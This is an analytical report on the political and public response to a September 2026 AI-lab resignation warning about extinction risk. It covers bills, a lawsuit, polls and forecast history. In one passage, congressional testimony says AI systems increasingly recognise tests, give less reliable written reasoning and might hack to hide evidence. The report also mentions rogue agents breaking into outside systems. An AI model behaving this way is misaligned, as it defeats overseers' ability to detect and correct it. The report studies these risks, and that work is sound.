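Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm more easily than the danger itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction,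 possibly in the next few years.

Hubinger's estimate is less alarming than it looks beside Coxon's. It covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline was about four years away. It also leaves close to a 90% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone in that time, and it is a personal judgement that nobody can check. His admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence, because he ran the relevant work and had little to gain from saying so.

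Coxon was an imperfect witness. He had spent three years at the two companies, but only about four months at Anthropic, or six weeks according to critics. He also worked on making models more capable, so he knew more about the speed of progress than about alignment. But he gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar complaint about safety, had reached about 6 million. The blog post attributes the difference to the replies. It uses Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", which means that people who privately share a view start to express it once they see others doing so. That is plausible, but Hubinger replied so quickly that the view counts can't separate his effect from Coxon's. Coxon had also given the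 Wall Street Journal an interview in advance, and two prominent executives had just told the public that AGI was here, which may have added to the attention.

### The heads of the labs call for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
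2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab SpaceXAI, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman also agreed and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

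Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause these statements, though it may have affected their timing. Amodei cited faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, not the resignation. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussion began before 8 September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also says that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response. Still, Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

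They disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that a private company shouldn't start the final stage of development. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and his first step let Anthropic set its own speed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. Musk also had a business interest, because Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him.

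### Congress wants to act

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) credits Coxon with starting the rush of calls for action in Washington. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had demanded urgent action. On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

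The clearest evidence that the warnings had an effect is in how Senator Bernie Sanders made his case for restricting AI. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He argued that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". This doesn't show that Coxon prompted the bill, and paddo writes that Sanders was already drafting one.

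Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on 23 September. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders also had the elections in mind, saying that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

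Other members wanted much less. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would make developers build a "kill switch" into any AI system so a person could shut it down. Support for a safety measure didn't always come with alarm about AI. Moran called for prudence that week and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a panel that Congress sets up to deal with one subject. Some members privately disliked the idea because the panel might take work away from existing committees. One senior Democrat, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people making them. The Democrat still supported the committee because it would save their own staff from studying AI in depth.

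The summer's reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems may have mattered as much as the warnings, since Jeffries and the sponsors of some of the bills cited those reports as reasons to act. Congress is also usually away for much of August, so some of the burst of activity may have come from members returning to work eight weeks before an election. House Democrats had already asked for AI company heads to testify that month.

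On 15 September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and vote on AI safeguards. Lori Trahan, one of the organisers, said: "We have legislative proposals ready. We just need the willpower to move them forward" (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). In John Kingdon's terms, the specialists already had a solution when the problem drew wide attention. But Johnson decided what the House voted on, and he indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead.

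On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small non-profit, testified before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. He gave a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). People would then oversee their AI systems much as a board of directors oversees a company, he said, relying on the systems' own explanations of what was happening.

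He also argued that misaligned systems would become harder to detect. They increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking, so they might hide the evidence.

Kokotajlo asked senators to make the companies much more open and to have them spend less of their computing power on AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were each using about half of theirs for it. Cutting that share to 10% would shift four-fifths of the computing power behind the race to customers and safety research. He told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed to pace the frontier but hadn't "meaningfully" done so yet. He proposed judging this by whether progress towards automated research slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

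### "A HOAX"

President Trump first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He then wrote that the threat to humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, thought Trump was attacking excessive regulation, and he wanted Congress to act soon, according to Prior (2026), *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*.

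Republican sceptics in the House had more specific objections. Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency" and asked why executives who feared their own technology didn't just stop developing it. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of using the government to suppress competitors. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex for Congress to deal with before the end of the year.

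Downing's question was fair. The labs feared falling behind less careful rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily delayed models later that autumn, so they had some freedom to slow down.

David Sacks, who had declared in 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). There was some coordination. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. But people who resign to make a public point often brief a newspaper first. The coordination helps explain why the news spread so fast, but it is little evidence of whether Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that he had, and announcing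 that Anthropic had no plan would be an odd way for an employee to promote the company.

On 3 October, by contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the labs responsible for managing the risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." He also said that the United States couldn't lose its lead to China, but slowing down could threaten that lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down too.

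Bessent did take some of the danger seriously. He had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Trump had said a few days earlier that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China, so he and Bessent may have disagreed about how far such talks should go.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

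Bessent and Downing both assumed that companies were free to slow down. A company can slow down alone, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to produce less. Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit is among the best-documented effects of the episode because the plaintiffs based their case on the statements themselves. It also made further statements riskier, since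 an executive who publicly agrees with a rival about slowing down might give the plaintiffs more evidence.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The government could use guidance to tell companies which safety discussions it was unlikely to challenge, but that wouldn't necessarily stop customers from suing.

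### From the midterms to December

Some candidates talked about the warnings. According to a report that appears alongside Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who won re-election on 3 November, used his victory speech to attack "the titans of Silicon Valley" for building something that they themselves say "risks human extinction". The speech doesn't show that the issue won him any votes.

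Democrats made large gains in the Senate. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for party leader that the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He named AI safety as one of three priorities, along with affordability and accountability, and asked the next leader to have a plan ready on the first day. He suggested a select committee and said that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Coxon, Amodei and Kokotajlo had all warned about recursive self-improvement, but Hickenlooper cited only "AI experts", so his letter shows the influence of such warnings in general rather than any one person's.

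The proposal for a select committee had gained support by then. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan one in late September. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argued for a joint committee of both chambers. Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

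By 4 December, lawmakers had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table also includes three narrower proposals from September.

| Proposal | Public by | What it would do |
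|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, later revised | Create the regulator, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| Kill-switch bill | 11 September | Make developers build a way for people to shut AI systems down |
| Bill on "rogue" AI agents | 18 September | Have a federal agency write standards for identifying agents on a network and cutting them off |
| Superintelligence ban | 23 September | Ban AI that exceeds human capabilities |
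| MONITOR Act | 4 December | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | 4 December | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Coxon's resignation can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act, which was public nearly seven weeks earlier. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July version as a proposal for audits and transparency reports, drawn from a broader AI bill. If the power to block models was added later, the warnings could have helped to strengthen the bill, but the only evidence for that would be the timing.

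The SAFE AI Act is more closely connected to what the labs' leaders said. In September, Amodei asked for evaluators inside companies and limits on the rate of progress, and the draft contains both. Its sponsors may have taken these ideas from him or from the specialists who influenced him. The draft goes further than the first step he proposed, because its evaluators would work for the government.

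None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, and a larger Democratic majority wouldn't be enough to pass them. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 67 senators.

Delay matters more if the forecasts senators heard in September are right. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be doing all of the labs' research by a date less than six months after that.

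## Do people change their minds when told that AGI is near?

Members of Congress reacted to the warnings of September 2026 within days. The public seems less responsive, at least to predicted dates. In the most direct experiment so far, Americans who read that AI might replace many workers within two years were not measurably more worried than those who read that it would take 36 years. Longer accounts of what AI might do have had clearer effects, but more on people's expectations than on the policies they support. In one poll at the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Pollsters word this question in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the concern was new.

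### One forecast, three dates

In March 2024 two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. These groups were told that the "transformative AI" responsible would arrive either soon (2026 for one group, 2030 for another) or much later (2060 for the third). The fourth group read no date.

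Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how much they worried about job loss. They also gave their views on limiting automation, paying for retraining, funding AI research and introducing a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects people's judgement of risks. If nearer threats feel more pressing, people given an earlier date should have worried more and demanded more action. But according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the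 fourth group, but they didn't want different policies.

The combined result is weak evidence about the effect of the predicted date, because all three groups had read that experts expected AI to replace many workers, which could have worried them whatever the year. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group is a better test, because only the date differed. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that participants who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one.

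The group that read the 2060 forecast was the only single group that worried significantly more about job loss. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the question was about losing jobs within the next decade, so a forecast for 36 years ahead made people more worried about the next ten. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 sounded more believable. That is plausible, but they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, and a study with several groups and questions can produce an odd result by chance.

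The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, chance alone will rarely make two random groups of that size differ by more than about 5.6 percentage points, so a real effect of three points could easily be missed. Combining three groups lowers that margin to about 4.6 points, which may help explain why the combined comparison showed an increase in concern when most of the separate ones didn't.

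By March 2024, people had also been hearing claims in the news that AGI is near for more than a year, including those in the group that read no date, so one more short text from unnamed experts may have added little. Public figures, by contrast, repeat their forecasts for weeks, and listeners may trust or distrust them for other reasons. But an experiment that Choi published in 2023 found that people saw more risk in AI when they read that its effects were near rather than distant, so the question isn't settled.

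A more important limit is that Menon and Zhang asked about job losses rather than catastrophe. People can dismiss a forecast of job losses because they trust their own skills or expect new kinds of work to appear, but neither belief offers much comfort about extinction. The policies also differ, since someone who dislikes basic income on principle may still want the government to test AI models. The experiment therefore can't show whether the end-of-decade deadline in Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning mattered. Researchers could find out by giving random groups the same extinction warning with different dates, then asking about testing, licensing or a pause.

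Years of claims that AGI is near don't seem to have given the public short timelines, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and 2037 for the public.

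The public's near-term forecasts were almost the same as the experts'. AI could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half doublings, yet the public's median answers imply that this would take about ten years. People seem to accept that AI is improving quickly now but not expect that pace to continue, which may be why a claim that AGI is two years away sounds implausible to them.

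### Messages that change opinions more

A longer message can change people's minds more than a predicted date for AGI can. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 others a similar article on its benefits, and another 1,330 only a short definition of AI. All of them then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Change compared with people who read only the definition | Article on risks | Article on benefits |
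|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Support for federal regulation | +0.21 | No clear effect |

The article on risks had larger effects than the one on benefits, but it changed people's expectations of AI almost four times as much as their support for regulation. It also made them trust science slightly less. In an earlier experiment, single sentences had much weaker effects. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a hopeful sentence and 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

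The mock articles listed many risks and benefits together, so nobody can tell which ones affected readers. The researchers also dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group read no article and couldn't be filtered this way, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than that group. Participants answered the questions immediately after reading, and a second article making the opposite case might have changed their minds back.

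In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then took questions for about 45 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the views of 89 audience members before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower people rose from 50% to 70%.

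Most participants (61%) didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six points. The median could jump by 20 points because participants chose from seven ranges, so a few people moving up by one range was enough to shift it that far. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

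These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Still, the event suggests that an hour of reasons and objections can change some newcomers' minds, even though reading a sentence with a date didn't do so in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

### The advice to talk about jobs and children

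Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. It recommends talking about jobs and children instead, to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

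An October 2025 study aimed to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time, chosen at random from 18 covering six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

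This method always ranks something last, even if people find every message persuasive. It also relies on people's guesses about what would make them act, not on whether they took an action such as signing a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could matter a great deal. One about a chatbot acting as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and different messages about extinction might have done better. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, so they were testing a strategy for their own field.

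Other evidence complicates the advice about jobs. In the campaigners' own focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. That fits Menon and Zhang's finding that forecasts of job losses raised concern but not support for policies. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, fear and a credible message did the most to make people see AI as risky, but persuading people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. Fear was a major reason for supporting a pause.

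Trippenbach and colleagues also noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the letters of 2023. Coxon's post, less than a year after their paper, shows that a warning about extinction can attract enormous attention, particularly when it comes from someone who has just resigned over it. However, the number of views doesn't show how many people would sign a petition or vote on the issue.

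### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Another objection to these warnings is that they are too persuasive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that year that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts money and lawmakers' attention from existing harms. Some critics add that the focus on future dangers suits technology companies because they would rather discuss future machines than the faults of products they already sell.

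The argument assumes that attention is limited, so worrying more about extinction leaves less of it for bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people's concerns trade off this way. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

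The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The critics would expect concern about immediate harms to fall at the same time. The table shows how that concern compared with the control group's.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
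| AI can cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (ten-point scale) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (ten-point scale) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many, some would appear to come true by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the 0.18 rise in the first experiment was statistically significant.

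The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence. It didn't appear again in the third experiment, which was larger. However, half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the results don't rule out some distraction in Britain.

Participants also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than catastrophes. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally. Anyone who took a threat to humanity literally should have rated its impact much higher, so some participants may have pictured something milder, or the scale may have been too coarse to show the difference.

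A survey like this can't settle what happens in newspapers or legislatures. Participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and spends four of them on loss of control. That leaves six for everything else, even if every member worries about bias as much as before. Present harms would get less attention unless the warnings also persuaded the committee to hold more hearings. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

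Institutions' actions in 2023 give the critics some support. At Bletchley, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with extreme dangers, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British hosts replied that other international bodies and national governments were already working on those subjects.

Work on AI's present harms continued to grow in 2023. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights, and President Biden's executive order covered discrimination and fraud as well as catastrophic risks. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The extinction warnings clearly didn't stop this funding,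 though nobody knows how much the funders would have given without them.

### Concern in the polls

Polls that repeat the same question can show whether a whole country is becoming more worried, although they cannot isolate the effect of a message as experiments can. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since Quinnipiac asked the same question in March, even though the September warnings came between the two polls.

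The warnings may still have affected people, since someone can become much more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot useful at work. In the same poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Without earlier results for that question, we can't tell whether the 73% total was an increase.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their 19-point rise would add a little under five points to the national figure.

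Liberals and conservatives saw the same product launches and could read the same warnings, so neither the launches nor the warnings can easily explain the split alone. Politics probably contributed, since President Trump and David Sacks had both dismissed the threat. Conservatives might otherwise have become more worried too. Earlier, among the local officials that Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose much more among Republicans than among Democrats.

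The YouGov comparison has only two dates, more than three years apart, so it can't show whether liberals became worried gradually or all at once. Some people may also have changed their political label. But the gap appears in other questions too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

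Politico also ran a poll that month on the odds that AI will lead to human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives its main figure as 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the result to mean that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk. Both figures may come from the same poll, so they may not be separate findings. Landymore's title may also overstate the result, since people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified.

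### Why different polls don't make a trend

It is tempting to put these figures in order of date and draw a line through them.

| Date | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | US voters | 70% agreed |
| September 2026 | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | US liberals and conservatives | 61% and 44% were |
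| 18–21 September 2026 | How serious are AI's risks? | US Democrats, independents and Republicans | 53%, 45% and 29% said very serious |
| 30 September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | US adults | 73% were |

Comparing polls that asked different questions can make the warnings seem to have either failed or worked. The table's first and last rows show a rise of just three points in three years, which would suggest that the warnings failed. Comparing YouGov's figures of 42% and 45% from 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% would instead suggest a surge.

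Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end human life. She might tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, since it asks only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. She might also agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. But YouGov asked in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) whether this was a realistic or unrealistic prospect, and she might well choose unrealistic. Polls from the same month could therefore put her on both sides of public opinion, even though she never changed her mind.

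A small change to a question can affect the answers. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but told people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The Harvard audience's median answer was already 50% before the talk. Much of the difference must come from who chose to attend, but the added assumption would also push the answers up, because it ruled out anyone stepping in to prevent a disaster.

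Survey results depend just as much on who is asked. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, compared with 70% of American voters the year before. These are different groups, so the gap isn't evidence that concern fell by 30 points in a year.

A better approach is to ask the same question continuously. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated survey that asks Americans every day how much they support or oppose developing AI, so that researchers can compare answers from before, during and after an event. A similar daily question about extinction could have shown whether concern jumped after 8 September 2026. But it couldn't have separated the effect of Coxon's resignation from the effects of the release of GPT-6 Astra or the reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, because people heard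 about all of them within a few weeks.

### Why worried people may vote on something else

Most polls about AI ask only how people feel about AI, but voters choose between candidates who also differ on prices, health care and immigration. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The September warnings may have moved AI up the list, but a rise in concern alone wouldn't show that.

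People also give up nothing by supporting regulation in a poll. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Slower development mainly hurts companies and investors. Fewer people might agree if the question mentioned higher prices or losing a tool they used every day.

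Agreement on that scale can make an issue less important in an election. If both candidates promise safety standards, a voter who cares about them has no reason to prefer either one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue despite its expected effects on jobs. Their survey covered AI's economic effects and was published in March, before the September warnings. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's September poll suggests that AI may be becoming more polarising in the United States.

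Voters who worry about AI have different fears about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. A politician could respond to the larger group with tougher laws on fraud or weapons and do nothing for alignment. Most Americans (74%) also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some may believe an executive who says AI is dangerous but still reject the executive's proposal for dealing with it.

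Organised interests tend to have more influence over policy on issues that voters don't treat as a priority. This is the campaigners' best argument for trying to make AI matter more to voters, whatever message they use. A partisan divide could help them by giving voters a reason to choose between candidates. But if concern keeps rising mainly among liberals, the divide could also make Republican senators less willing to provide the votes that most AI bills would need.

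## What happens to trust when a forecast is wrong?

Senators may also stop listening if AGI keeps failing to arrive on the dates they have heard. Many people who worry about AI fear that if a famous prediction of near AGI misses its date, nobody will believe a later warning that is right. History supports part of this fear. Britain cut AI research after the field failed to deliver what it had promised, and critics do use missed forecasts against new warnings. But *AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast, still had a Senate audience after critics declared it a failure about a year before 2027 began. Its lead author testified there in September 2026, and by November he and his co-authors had moved their dates back towards 2027.

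### Did failed forecasts cause the cuts of the 1970s?

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and looked up the original forecasts. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978.

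Later writers often exaggerate the optimism of AI's founders. Herbert Simon was optimistic about AI but expected people to keep an economic advantage in many kinds of work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

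Around 1973 the Pentagon's research agency reduced its funding for AI, and the applied mathematician James Lighthill criticized the field in a review for Britain's Science Research Council. He complained that AI's discoveries had not had the major impact researchers had promised. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on Lighthill's report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. This is the best historical case for the fear that wrong forecasts damage trust, because Lighthill himself connected the field's poor results with its earlier promises.

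The American cuts had other causes. In 1966 an advisory committee found that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the government cancelled its translation projects. A 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for that research largely disappeared. Congress also told the Pentagon to fund research with a military purpose instead of basic science. None of these decisions depended on anyone's date for AGI. One historian of the field thinks overall funding held up through the 1970s and describes the decade from 1975 as a boom.

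Failed forecasts seem to have affected the forecasters for longer. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published predictions and found only three from between 1971 and 1992. The collection is far from complete, but the histories also describe researchers who had learned to be careful. In 1984, when funding was growing rapidly again, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter".

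These researchers had promised benefits to the people who paid them. A government loses its money if it pays for a translation machine and doesn't get one, but it may lose very little by hearing a mistaken warning. Research on false alarms is therefore a closer comparison for such warnings.

### False alarms about tornadoes

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, apparently because people there had become slower to take shelter.

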